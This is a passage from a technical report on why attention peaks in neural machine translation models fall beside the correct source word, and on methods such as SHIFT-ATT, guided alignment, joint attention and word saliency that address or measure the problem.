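Context mixing is the spread of one word's information into the encoder states of other positions. A recurrent encoder that reads the German clause from left to right computes the state at "hat" from the state at "gelesen", so the state at "hat" can contain everything the decoder needs to produce "read". If the decoder learns to get "read" from there, the translation is correct but the peak is one word too far right. Training rewards correct output words regardless of where the peak is, so it does not push the peak back to "gelesen".

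*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) suggests that off-by-one attention probably arises because recurrent connections or self-attention can pass the relevant information to neighbouring states, and the model can learn this pattern. Koehn and Knowles used encoders that read in both directions, so information could travel either way and attention could shift to either side.

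The convolutional models fit this explanation well. Gehring and colleagues used one stack of convolutions to compute the attention scores and another to compute the vectors that the weights multiply. Each layer combines three neighbouring positions, so after five layers a vector can depend on 11 words. The vector at one position may then mainly describe the next word, and the scoring stack can learn to give that position a high weight when the decoder needs the next word. Gehring and colleagues reported the shift in encoders whose second stack had several layers.

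In the English–Vietnamese model, attention shifted to the left, which also fits a source shift. Nguyen and Chiang fed the encoder the source sentences in reverse order. If an encoder reads only from right to left, information about "said" can reach the state at "Telekom", which it reads later, but not the state of any word to the right of "said". A source shift would therefore have to be to the left. A step shift would look the same in this sentence, so we can't tell the two apart from the direction alone.

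Nguyen and Chiang's correction is better evidence about the cause. They added a component that averages the source words' embeddings using the same attention weights, and uses the result to help predict the output word. The embedding of "Telekom" contains no information about "said", so a peak on "Telekom" no longer helps to produce "nói". In the plotted example, the peaks moved to the correct words. The model still computed its weights at the same point, so the timing had not made the shift unavoidable. Timing may still have contributed, because the component also made it more useful for the model to anticipate the next word.

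*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* reports attention to helpful context words. This does not explain well why attention would always peak next to the expected word, because the most important context word would not be the immediate neighbour every time.

### Removing the encoder

If context mixing causes much of the misalignment, attention should align better when the vectors it attends to contain no context. The 2019 simplification study tested this with Transformers that had no encoder. Their decoders attended directly to the source words' embeddings, with a position signal added to each.

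Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, made a similar comparison without removing the encoder. They froze a trained Transformer and added one attention layer, which had to predict the next output word from source information alone. They trained versions of this layer on plain embeddings and on the encoder's output. The next table gives the AER, in per cent, for both studies.

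| Study | Direction | Attending to embeddings | Attending to encoder states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder-free Transformer | German to English | 41 | 43 |
| Encoder-free Transformer | Chinese to English | 46 | 43 |
| Added attention layer | German to English | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Added attention layer | English to German | 41.1 | 35.7 |

Embeddings gave slightly better alignments for German to English and worse ones for the other two directions. This would be surprising if context mixing were the main source of alignment errors in these models. The added layer worked best when it attended to the average of the embedding and the encoder state, with AERs of 31.5 and 34.7. Zenkel and colleagues speculate that a source vector should contain context but also stay close to the original word.

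Neither experiment is a clean test of adjacent-peak attention, though. AER counts every wrong link equally, so it doesn't show whether one-word shifts became rarer, and neither study had established that its ordinary Transformer had such shifts. Without an encoder, the decoder also has to collect context from several source words itself. This probably explains why attention had higher entropy in every layer of the Finnish–English models without an encoder. Translation also got worse, falling from 32.6 to 29.5 BLEU for German to English and from 20.9 to 18.5 for Chinese to English. The need to collect context could therefore raise AER even if removing context mixing had helped.

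### How similar are neighbouring states?

A peak on the wrong word matters less if the encoder states are similar. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues measured this similarity in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) using conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states in the text. In LSTM encoders, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. On IMDB film reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. When they shuffled the attention weights among positions, the models' predictions changed little.

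They also trained LSTMs with a penalty for high conicity. On the film reviews, the penalty reduced conicity to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Across their tasks, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions more than it had without the penalty. This makes it more likely that the position of the weights had been unimportant because the states were similar, and not because of some other property of LSTMs.

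Still, the states were not close to identical. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees from the mean, and 0.43 to about 65 degrees. The tasks were classification, inference, paraphrase detection and question answering, where the model produces one answer for a whole text. A translation model has to produce a different word at each step, so its encoder states probably have to differ more.

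Similar states would explain why a shift does little harm, but not why it occurs. If all the states were interchangeable, nothing would keep the peak exactly one word from the expected position. Context mixing explains a consistent shift better if a word's information spreads mainly to its immediate neighbours. To test that in a translation model, researchers would need to measure how much information each state contains about the words on either side, which an average over the whole text does not show.

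### The weights come before the word

A one-step shift could instead come from timing, since a translation model computes its attention weights before it chooses the output word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* with two translations that are identical up to some step and then diverge. The model gives both the same attention weights at the step where they diverge, even though the output words differ.

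Suppose a model has translated the German clause as far as "because he". Both "has read the book" and "read the book" would be good continuations. The expected peak is on "hat" if the next word is "has", and on "gelesen" if it is "read". But the source and the earlier output are the same in both cases, so the model computes the same attention weights. Whichever German word has the larger weight, the peak is wrong for one of the translations.

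This argument implies that some peaks must be wrong, but not that they consistently lag. A model could peak on the source word for the most probable continuation and usually be right. To explain a lag, one also has to assume that the decoder state mainly represents the word the decoder has just read. When the decoder is about to produce "read", its latest input is "has". If the state mostly represents "has", its best match among the source words is "hat".

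Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in a German–English Transformer. For each decoder layer, they trained a small network to convert the decoder state into a word embedding, then looked for the closest word in the same sentence. This method identified the word the decoder had just read more than 98% of the time in every layer. It identified the word about to be produced 83.5% of the time in the best layer and much less often in the bottom layers.

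### Does it help to show attention the next word?

If attention errors come mainly from not knowing the next output word, giving the attention mechanism that word should fix most of them. Peter, Nix and Ney (2017) tried this in *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*. They added the next output word as an input to the scoring function of a recurrent German–English model, which scores positions with the additive formula of Bahdanau and colleagues.

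When the researchers trained the whole model with the next word visible to the attention mechanism, the model learned to encode that word in the attention weights, which stopped resembling an alignment. Adding noise to the attention did not help. The researchers then froze the encoder and decoder of an ordinary trained model and continued training with the next word visible only to the attention mechanism. AER fell from 38.1 to 33.9, still above the 21.0 for GIZA++.

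Giving the attention mechanism the next word therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap to GIZA++. This suggests that timing was a minor cause of error in that model, but the frozen decoder limits what the result can show. If the decoder had learned to get "read" from the state at "hat", an attention mechanism given "read" as the next word would still do best by selecting "hat". The experiment thus corrects errors caused by the missing word but leaves any source shift in place. Peter and colleagues also got an AER of 19.0 by combining the visible word with training on reference alignments.

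Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Target Foresight Based Attention for Neural Machine Translation* that the trick cannot be used in actual translation, because the next word is not yet available. They instead propose an attention model that uses implicit information about that word.

### Reading the alignment one step later

SHIFT-ATT, the method of Chen and colleagues, avoids the problem by changing which row the analyst reads. Let $W^l_{i,j}$ be the attention weight on source word $j$ at output step $i$, averaged over the heads in decoder layer $l$. The usual method links output word $i$ to the source word with the largest $W^l_{i,j}$. SHIFT-ATT uses the next row:

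$$S_{i,j} = W^l_{i+1,j}$$

SHIFT-ATT then links output word $i$ to the source word with the largest $S_{i,j}$. By step $i+1$, the decoder has received word $i$ as input, so the weights can depend on it. In the German example, SHIFT-ATT takes the source of "has" from the row computed when the model predicts "read". With the step shift shown earlier, that row peaks on "hat", the correct source word. For the last output word, SHIFT-ATT uses the row for the end token.

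The method needs no retraining and leaves the translations unchanged. For German to English, AER fell from 33.3 to 20.9. It fell by 6.2 to 13.0 points in the seven other directions that Chen and colleagues tested, which paired English with German, French, Romanian and Chinese. Merging the alignments from both German–English directions gave an AER of 17.9, almost the same as GIZA++'s 17.8.

These improvements come from both the later step and a change of layer. The usual method worked best in layer five of six, and SHIFT-ATT in layer three. The next table gives SHIFT-ATT's AER in each layer.

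| Direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| English to German | 27.4 | 31.3 | 25.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

In layer five, reading the German–English alignment one step later raises AER from 33.3 to 80.5. Attention in that layer is on the source of the next output word, so reading a step later uses the attention row for the wrong word. The lower layers mostly attend to the source of the word just read. The same Transformer can therefore seem to have a step shift in layer three but not in layer five. Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-weighted attention showed the same contrast in the layer they scored.

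Averaging attention over all the layers mixes the two timings. For German–English, the average gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 40.9 with the usual row and 54.7 with the later one, both much worse than the best single layer. A plot of this average may show two peaks in the same row, one for the previous output word and one for the next.

The division between layers developed during training. Early on, layers three and four aligned the word just read, and layers five and six aligned the next word. As translation improved, layer four switched to the next word, and layers one and two began to align the word just read. Layer six later became worse at aligning the next word. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer five's alignment had made this task unnecessary for layer six, whose attention may then have collected other information.

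### Choosing a layer without human alignments

An analyst usually has no human alignments for choosing the layer, so Chen and colleagues choose it by agreement between two models:

1. Train one model from German to English and another from English to German.
2. Extract SHIFT-ATT alignments from each of the six layers in both models.
3. Compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which makes 36 pairs, by calculating the AER of one alignment with the other as the reference.
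4. Use the pair of layers with the lowest AER.

The lowest value was 34.2, for layer three in both models. Human alignments of the test set confirmed that layer three was the best choice in both directions.

Agreement between the two models' links is a good check for a lag, because the links differ when both models have the same lag. Suppose the two languages have the same word order and both models attend one output word late. The German–English model then links the fourth English word to the third German word, while the English–German model links the fourth English word to the fifth German word. The links also differ if both models' attention is shifted to the left in the source. But if one model's attention is shifted to the left and the other's to the right, both models produce the same wrong links, so high agreement is evidence of a good alignment but doesn't prove it.

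### What SHIFT-ATT explains about the 2017 model

SHIFT-ATT shows that attention can look badly misaligned when it is well aligned with the previous output word. If the attention in Koehn and Knowles's German–English model was shifted by one step, it contained a good alignment, but they compared it with the wrong rows. Good translations would then be unsurprising, although it would still be unclear how the model chose the next word while attending to the source of the previous one. Context mixing might be part of the answer, because the state at that source word can contain information about its neighbours.

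Chen and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to recurrent models, because they studied a Transformer. Its upper layers can locate the next word while its lower layers process the previous one. A recurrent model like the one Bahdanau and colleagues designed has one attention distribution per step, which has to supply all the source information for the next word. It is therefore harder to explain why such a model would attend to a word it has already translated.

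Timing also can't explain why only one of the six models had the problem, because the timing is the same in all six. Context mixing can't explain this either, because all six encoders pass information between neighbouring words. Both accounts explain how attention can shift without harming the translation, but they don't explain why it shifted in translation from German to English and not from English to German.

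Attention may shift to the neighbouring word by chance during training. If a decoder can translate equally well by attending to a word or to its neighbour, small differences early in training might determine which it learns. Gehring and colleagues found the shift in only some of their convolutional models, which fits this idea. Training the German–English model from several random starting points would test it. If the shift appeared in every run, the cause would more likely be the data or the translation direction.

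For a recurrent model, a source shift caused by context mixing seems somewhat more likely than a step shift. Nguyen and Chiang corrected a similar displacement without changing when the model computes its attention weights, and Peter and colleagues gained little by revealing the next word. But both results come from other models, and the first is based on a plotted example. A direct test would apply each of the two corrections to the German–English model's peaks and see which raises its match score towards those of the other five models.

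## How alignment is learned, and what correcting it changes

Training minimises $-\log p(y_t)$ for each correct output word $y_t$, so it rewards predicting the right word regardless of where attention peaks. An alignment that looks wrong can therefore mean that the model can't find the source information it needs, which harms the translation, or that it finds the information where a human annotator would not look, which may do no harm.

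Given this, it is a little surprising that attention matches word alignments as often as it does. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for why this happens in recurrent models with one attention head.

### Word knowledge first, attention second

At the start of training, the attention weights are nearly uniform, so every output step receives roughly the same average of the encoder states. The model can still learn from this average that "cat" in the source makes "chat" likely somewhere in the output. Once the encoder state for "cat" predicts "chat" by itself, putting more weight on that state raises the probability of "chat", so training increases that weight.

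Snell and colleagues measure this word knowledge with a probe:

$$\beta_{t,l} = N([h_l, s_t])_{y_t}$$

Here $h_l$ is the encoder state at source position $l$, $s_t$ is the decoder state, and $N$ is the part of the network that turns these states into output probabilities. The probe $\beta$ is the probability that the model would give the correct word $y_t$ if all the attention were on position $l$. The theory is that attention moves towards positions where $\beta$ is high.

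To study how the word knowledge arises, they simplify the model until they can analyse it. This proxy model has uniform attention, uses a word embedding in place of each encoder state, and drops the decoder state:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W e_{x_l}\right)$$

$L$ is the source length, $e_{x_l}$ the embedding of the source word at position $l$, and $W$ a trained matrix. The proxy makes the same prediction at every output step, so it treats both sentences as unordered bags of words. When training starts, the probability that source word $i$ gives to output word $o$ changes in proportion to

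$$C_{i,o} - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o'} C_{i,o'}$$

where $|O|$ is the size of the output vocabulary. The count $C_{i,o}$ goes up by $1/L$ each time the two words occur in the same sentence pair. IBM Model 1 builds the same table of counts in its first pass through the data.

Suppose the training data are "the cat sleeps" / "le chat dort", "the dog sleeps" / "le chien dort" and "the cat eats" / "le chat mange". The count for "chat" is 0.67 with both "the" and "cat", and 0.33 with "sleeps". But "the" occurs in every sentence, so its average count over the five French words is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "cat" and for "sleeps". Subtracting these averages leaves 0.07 for "the", 0.27 for "cat" and −0.07 for "sleeps". Of the links to "chat", the one from "cat" therefore grows fastest, and attending to "cat" later helps the model most when it produces "chat".

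### How well the account predicts real attention

If word knowledge comes first, a model should be able to acquire it without ever learning to attend. To test this, the researchers trained models whose attention stayed uniform throughout, and compared the resulting probe with the attention of normally trained models. They counted an output word as an agreement if the attention peak was among the probe's top 5% of source positions, which means the top two in a 22-word sentence. The table gives the percentage of agreements in three of their translation tasks, with the proxy compared in the same way.

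| Comparison | Image captions, English–German | Talks, German–English | News, Italian–Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal attention and the uniform-attention model's probe | 31 | 36 | 29 |
| Normal attention and the same model's own probe | 49 | 55 | 52 |
| Uniform-attention model's probe and the proxy's | 34 | 39 | 39 |
| Chance | 7 | 7 | 6 |

All the figures are well above chance, so a model can learn a useful amount about word translation before it learns where to attend. Still, the uniform-attention model's probe fails to predict about two thirds of the attention peaks. For comparison, the researchers retrained the normal model from another random start. Its attention reached the same 36% agreement with the first run on talks when it was predicting about 36% of words correctly, compared with 67% at the end of training. The account therefore describes early training better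 than the final attention map. The agreement figures are also slightly high, because agreement rose and then fell during uniform training and the researchers reported the maximum.

They also tried the reverse order in text classifiers, training only the attention layer and freezing everything else at its random starting values. The resulting attention agreed with normal attention on 8–19% of texts, compared with 18–65% for the uniform-attention probe. Attention seems to learn little without word knowledge to guide it.

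### Data on which a model fails to learn to copy

Oddly, the account predicts that attention would have nothing to guide it if the model only had to copy inputs that each contain the same 40 words in a random order. Every source word would occur with every output word in every training pair, so all the counts in the table would be equal, the expression above would be zero for every pair of words, and the proxy couldn't learn which words match.

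The single-head model failed to learn the task in some of 20 runs from different random starts. When the researchers instead drew each input's 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, every run succeeded. This version has far more possible inputs, but the counts are informative because a word missing from the input is also missing from the output.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that the model cannot learn to copy in the first case, since it did learn in some runs. The result is still good evidence for the account. One of the researchers writes that they had expected the model to learn such an easy task every time, until the theory predicted otherwise.

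Using several attention heads makes this failure less likely. The researchers built eight-head models from starting points they had already tested in single-head models. The model usually failed if all eight starting points were bad, but one good one was usually enough for it to succeed. If half of random starting points were bad, eight independent heads would all be bad only 0.4% of the time. Since one head is enough to express the solution, the extra heads help by making the model more likely to find it.

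### Two assumptions that can fail

Snell and colleagues say their account relies on two assumptions that aren't always true. One is that information about a word stays in the encoder state at its own position. They tested this with a classifier that had to detect one keyword in a sequence of 40 words, again with attention fixed at uniform. Early in training, the state at the keyword was the best evidence that the keyword was present. After long training, the last state of the sequence was the best evidence, followed by the state just after the keyword, while the keyword's own state was no better than average.

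This suggests how ordinary training could produce both patterns of degenerate attention. If attention goes wherever the probe is highest, and context mixing has already moved the information, the peak could end up on the next word or stay at the end of the sequence. This is conjecture, because attention remained uniform in the classifier, whereas in a normal model it starts to sharpen much earlier. It would help explain why two runs of the same model might differ, since the result would depend on whether attention or context mixing developed faster. It also fits the nearly constant attention in dialogue models, because the words of a message predict few particular words of the reply.

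The other assumption is that the model can learn to attend wherever the probe is highest. In one test, the model had to rearrange 40 words according to a fixed permutation of their positions. Words matched in the same way as in the copying task with 60 words, so the uniform-attention probe behaved identically. The copying model always reached perfect accuracy within 300 training steps, while the rearranging model always failed. Recurrent networks learn to attend to positions in order much more easily, regardless of how much they have learned about the words.

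Even if both assumptions hold, the best attention weights are not always highest at the most informative position. The paper's appendix gives an example with three possible output words and three source positions. Attending only to position 1 gives the correct word a probability of 1/3, while attending only to position 2 or only to position 3 gives it less than 0.01. Position 2 is strong evidence for one wrong word and against the other, and position 3 is the reverse. Splitting the weight equally between positions 2 and 3 makes the errors largely cancel and raises the correct word's probability to about 0.86, so the best attention gives no weight to position 1, which any alignment would pick.

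Such extreme cases are probably rare, but milder ones may not be. One image-caption model was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the attention weights that minimise the loss. The peak of those weights was among the probe's top 5% of positions for only 53% of output words.

### A diagonal that ignores the words

The failure on the fixed permutation raises the possibility that attention follows positions as well as words. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, separate the two by splitting each encoder state into three parts:

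$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

The position part, $\mu_t$, is the average of all the states at position $t$ over many sentences. The content part, $\chi_x$, is the average of what remains for word $x$ after subtracting the position part. The remainder, $\Delta h_t$, includes the effects of neighbouring words. Decoder states split the same way. Since the attention score is the dot product of an encoder state and a decoder state, it becomes a sum of nine terms, and the researchers can measure how much each contributes.

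They first trained networks to replace each letter in a sequence with a number, so that A always became 1 and B always became 2. Attention formed a clean diagonal, and the product of the two position parts explained nearly all of it. At step 7, the decoder attended to position 7 regardless of the letter there. The letter affected only the next stage, where the content part of the encoder state pointed towards the correct output.

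A heat map from this network would look like a perfect alignment, but the attention weights would be about the same for any other sequence. Networks trained to reverse the sequence learned a reversed diagonal in the same way. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where position does not indicate which letter to attend to, the position term was negligible and terms that depended on the letters determined the attention weights instead.

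Position-driven attention can go wrong when a sentence departs from the usual pattern. The researchers also used a dataset of simple commands in which the input word "and" has no output, so each "and" moves later input words one place further from their outputs. The networks adjusted their position terms to the average displacement, and these terms still accounted for more than 77% of the attention scores. In an input with one more "and" than average, attention would presumably peak one word away from the correct one unless the content terms corrected it.

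English-to-French translation relied much less on position, and no single term dominated. The French sentences were about 20% longer on average, so the twelfth French word corresponds on average to the tenth English word, and the position parts drifted towards earlier English words as the sentence went on. In the recurrent network, position was still the largest contribution near the start of a sentence, where this difference is small. A neat diagonal over the first few words is therefore weak evidence that attention has matched them by meaning.

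On the command dataset, too, two networks that predicted at least 98% of output words correctly had strange-looking attention. In the recurrent network, successive outputs tended to attend to the same encoder state at the end of a phrase, which looks like narrow word attention over a short span. The command "run twice" becomes "RUN RUN", and the recurrent network's state at "twice" was almost the same as if the input had been "run" again. The non-recurrent network couldn't store the verb at "twice", so its attention peaked on the word before, "run". An analyst who had aligned the second "RUN" with "twice" would record that peak as off by one, although it is where the necessary information is.

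These are small networks with a single attention head, and the recurrent ones read the input in only one direction. The researchers suggest that Transformers may behave similarly, but they did not test full Transformers.

### Training attention to match an alignment

If training doesn't reward correct peaks, one obvious remedy is to add a reward. Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, align the training sentences with GIZA++ and then penalise attention that disagrees:

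$$\text{loss} = -w_2 \log p(y \mid x) - \frac{w_1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} A_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$$

Here $T$ is the number of output words, $\alpha_{ti}$ is the attention weight, and $A_{ti}$ is 1 if GIZA++ links output word $t$ only to source word $i$, or a fraction if it links the output word to several source words. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance alignment and translation. The alignments are needed only in training, so the finished model translates in the usual way.

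The penalty acts on both patterns of degenerate attention. The correct matrix in the earlier example gives each aligned word a weight of 0.80, so its average $-\log \alpha$ is 0.22. The average is 2.30 for the narrow matrix and 3.00 for the shifted one.

Chen, Matusov and colleagues wanted correct peaks for translating eBay product listings, which are full of brand names and model numbers. Their system replaced some of these with placeholders and used the attention weights to decide which source item to copy into each placeholder in the translation. Guided alignment and product category information together raised BLEU on product titles from 18.6 to 21.3. We can't tell from this figure how much guided alignment contributed.

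Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) made a cleaner comparison in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, training recurrent Chinese–English models on 1.8 million sentence pairs with and without an almost identical penalty. With the penalty, the alignment error rate (AER) fell from 50.6 to 43.3, compared with 30.6 for GIZA++ itself, and BLEU rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points on three test sets. In one training sentence, the unsupervised model's attention for "following" peaked on the Chinese for "Pinochet", and supervision moved the peak to the word for "follow".

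On a much smaller dataset of 30,000 sentence pairs, the gain was about 5 BLEU points. This is expected under the two-stage account, because a model with little data learns few reliable word translations and so has little to guide its attention. *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) also reports that penalizing the distance between attention and alignment improved both the alignments and the translations for Chinese to English.

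The reason supervision helps is less clear. Liu and colleagues closed only about a third of the gap to GIZA++ but still gained around 2 BLEU points. They note that the penalty acts in the middle of the network, close to the encoder, so it may make the encoder easier to train as well as move the peaks. Some of the targets are also questionable as alignments. When GIZA++ left an output word unlinked, Liu and colleagues gave it the source word of the nearest linked output word, preferring the one to the right. For these words, the penalty trains attention to peak on a neighbour's source word, where an unsupervised model might have used an attention sink.

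Later work on Transformers mostly kept alignment and translation further apart. Li reports that Garg and colleagues applied a guided attention loss to only one head, which leaves the others free to collect whatever information is useful to the model. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) describes a separate alignment layer trained on alignments that the system had produced earlier. This lowered the AER of a single model from 21.5 to 16.0 for German–English and from 15.0 to 6.6 for English–French. The layer uses the whole translation, including later words, so it can't help produce one, and its accurate alignments don't show whether better peaks would improve the output.

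*Supervised Attention in Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2022) applies the idea to speech, where the alignment is between output symbols and stretches of audio. What counts as a correct peak is less obvious there. Palaskar and Metze's model recognised many utterances perfectly with peaks near the ends of words, so a penalty that spread the attention over each whole word might make the attention plot look better without giving the decoder any new information.

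### Limiting where attention can go

A different kind of correction builds the expected shape of the alignment into the model. Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2017), in *Local Monotonic Attention Mechanism for End-to-End Speech and Language Processing*, designed attention that can only move forward. At each output step, it works as follows:

1. The decoder state determines how far to move the centre of attention. An exponential function makes this distance positive, so the centre can never move back.
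2. A bell-shaped curve around the new centre gives nearby positions the most weight.
3. Ordinary attention scores the positions inside a small window around the centre.
4. The model multiplies the curve by these attention weights and uses the result to mix the encoder states.

The curve in step 2 depends on position and the scores in step 3 depend on content, a split similar to the one Aitken and colleagues found in trained networks. On the speech dataset TIMIT, the phoneme error rate was 23.8% with ordinary attention, 23.1% with the curve alone and 20.9% with the curve and the scores together. Moving attention forward therefore helped little unless the model also compared the content of the nearby states.

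Tjandra and colleagues also tested translation between languages with similar word order, using short travel phrases. BLEU rose from 49.0 to 51.2 for English to French and from 38.2 to 41.8 for Indonesian to English. An earlier form of local attention, whose window moves exactly one position per output word, scored 50.4 and 39.8. In speech, where each phoneme covers many audio frames, the model with this fixed step failed to train.

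The researchers did not measure alignment, so these results don't show that the peaks became more accurate. The design prevents a serious failure in which attention jumps back and repeats an earlier part of the input. Both patterns in this report can still occur, because the forward steps can be tiny, which would keep attention in nearly the same place, and the window always includes the neighbouring positions. The gains may also be partly due to the height of the curve, which varies from step to step. The weights therefore don't have to sum to one, and the model can reduce its use of the source without an attention sink.

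A centre that can't move back would be a poor fit for languages with very different word orders. When a model translates the German clause "weil er das Buch gelesen hat" into English, its attention has to jump to the final verb for "has" and then return to "das Buch".

### One prediction per source position

In ordinary attention, source positions can compensate for each other's errors, as in the example with a probability of 0.86. Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018) prevent this in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Their joint attention makes a separate prediction from each source position and averages the predictions using the attention weights, as statistical translation does with a hidden alignment. The model uses only the six positions with the largest weights to save computation, but training is still 20–30% slower than with ordinary attention.

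The central idea of the two-stage account holds exactly under joint attention. For a fixed set of encoder states, the average probability of the correct word is highest when all the weight is on the position that gives that word the highest probability. In the three-position example, this would be position 1, with a probability of 1/3. Further training would then have to make position 1 more informative, because the model could no longer combine the other two.

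The method improved BLEU by 0.8 to 1.7 points in five translation tasks. In three of them, the researchers also limited models trained with six positions to the top one when translating. These models still beat ordinary attention, for example by 28.4 to 27.7 BLEU for German to English. A single encoder state was therefore enough for each output word, although ordinary attention can mix all of them.

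Sharper attention does not fully explain joint attention's result. Hard attention, trained by random sampling, scored only 25.3 on the same task, and a method that sets many of the weights to zero scored 27.2. Shankar and colleagues report no alignment scores, and joint attention could still peak on a neighbouring word because the encoder states mix in context from other words. Joint attention makes it easier to tell which state the model used, but not which word that state describes.

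### Imposing one model's attention on another

The corrections above all train the model to work with its new attention. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tried a more drastic change, which often made translation much worse. They inserted attention maps from a trained Transformer (the teacher) into the attention of a new Transformer (the student) as it trained on 220,000 sentence pairs. They added the map to the student's own attention scores, averaged the two, multiplied them, or replaced the student's scores with the map. The table gives the student's BLEU scores when they did this in cross-attention.

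| Use of the teacher's attention map | German to English | French to English | Arabic to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Added | 16.9 | 21.0 | 36.1 |
| Averaged | 20.0 | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| Multiplied | 25.6 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Replaced | 15.7 | 16.6 | 13.7 |

Replacement lowered the score by about 10 points in two directions and by 27 in the third. The experiment differs from guided alignment in several ways, so these losses don't necessarily contradict the gains from guided alignment.

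The researchers explain the result by the order of the output words. They calculated each map from the human reference translation and gave it to the student at test time. If the student writes one extra word, every later row of the map is shifted by one step and belongs to the wrong output word, and the map prevents the model from recovering.

The scale of the maps is probably another problem. The researchers rescaled each map so that its values for one output word ran from 0 to 1, and then applied the softmax, which makes the largest weight only 2.7 times the smallest. With 20 source positions, one at 1 and the rest at 0, the peak would get a weight of 0.13 and each of the others 0.05. The student's attention is therefore nearly flat in every head whose scores are replaced, even if the teacher's peak was sharp and correct.

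Flat attention can't explain everything, though, because the researchers rescaled seven other kinds of map in the same way. For Arabic, replacing the scores with two of these gave a BLEU of 39.1 and 40.0, close to the original 40.7. The teacher's attention and the other five kinds all gave between 13.7 and 14.5. Such a sharp split looks more like a difference in how the training runs went than a gradual difference in map quality.

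Inserting the same maps into the encoder's self-attention had the opposite effect. Multiplying the student's scores by the teacher's attention map raised German-to-English BLEU from 25.8 to 45.8. The map depends on the reference translation, so it gives the student information about the answer, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues use these scores only to compare maps. A nearly diagonal map lowered the score to 21.6, so a regular pattern alone was not enough to improve translation.

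The study is good evidence that even slight interference from a fixed map disrupts cross-attention. But the imposed attention was nearly flat, identical across heads and sometimes attached to the wrong output word, so the study is weak evidence against correcting misplaced peaks.

### When a misplaced peak is the model's fault

A misplaced attention peak is a defect in the model if the encoder state at that position lacks the information needed to produce the output word. The clearest example is the copying task, where a model that never learns to attend also never learns to copy. A misplaced peak is also a defect in the system when software uses the peak directly, as eBay's did to fill in placeholders, even if the translation is otherwise perfect.

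The analyst has misinterpreted the attention if the state at the peak contains the necessary information, as with "run twice", or if the peak has been compared with the wrong output step, as happened in the cases SHIFT-ATT corrected. The German–English model of 2017 probably belongs here, because it translated well. But good translation doesn't prove that misplaced peaks are harmless. Liu and colleagues' model outperformed a phrase-based system on all three test sets without supervised attention, and still gained about 2 BLEU points when they added supervision.

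To separate the two explanations, one could train the same model twice with guided alignment, once on the correct links and once with every link moved one source word to the right. If the correct links improved translation more, the position of the peaks would matter for translation quality. If both sets of links improved it equally, the benefit would come from the extra training signal, and a consistent one-word shift would be a problem only for people reading the attention map.

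## Whether the peak marks the information the model uses

Retraining a model on shifted links takes a lot of compute. A check that takes less is to estimate which source words an output word depended on without using the attention weights, then compare the result with the attention peak. Researchers have made such estimates by computing gradients, removing source words one at a time, and masking parts of a speech recording. In most of these comparisons, attention carries information about what the output depends on, but its peak does not reliably identify the most important word.

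### Word saliency

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, estimate a source word's effect from its embedding $w$ and the probability $p$ that the model gives to the output word:

$$\psi = \frac{\partial p}{\partial w} \cdot w$$

The gradient $\partial p / \partial w$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with each component of the embedding. The word saliency is the dot product of this gradient with the embedding. To a first approximation, the saliency is how far $p$ would fall if the embedding were all zeros.

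In an invented example, a model is about to produce "chat", and the gradient is (0.10, −0.05) for both "cat" and "the". If the embedding of "cat" is (2, 1), its saliency is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the embedding of "the" is (−1, 2), its saliency is −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20, so "the" counts against "chat". An earlier measure used only the average size of the gradient's components, which is 0.075 for both words, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it. In one of Ding and colleagues' German–English examples, the earlier measure gave "nur" (only) a high score for the output word "should", although the translation left "nur" out. Word saliency gave "nur" a large negative value.

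Saliency also avoids the timing problem because it depends on which word is chosen. After "because he", it can point to different German words for "has" and for "read".

A gradient's main weakness is that it measures only the effect of very small changes. If a model gives "chat" a probability of 0.999, a tiny change to the embedding of "cat" hardly affects that probability, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing "cat" would ruin the translation. To reduce this problem, Ding and colleagues use SmoothGrad, a method from computer vision. They make 30 copies of the input, add random noise to the embeddings in each copy, and average the saliency scores.

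### Saliency compared with attention

Ding and colleagues trained a convolutional model, an LSTM and a Transformer, and had each one produce the human reference translations. They linked each output word to the source word with the highest score and compared the links with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER) for German to English as a percentage.

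| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
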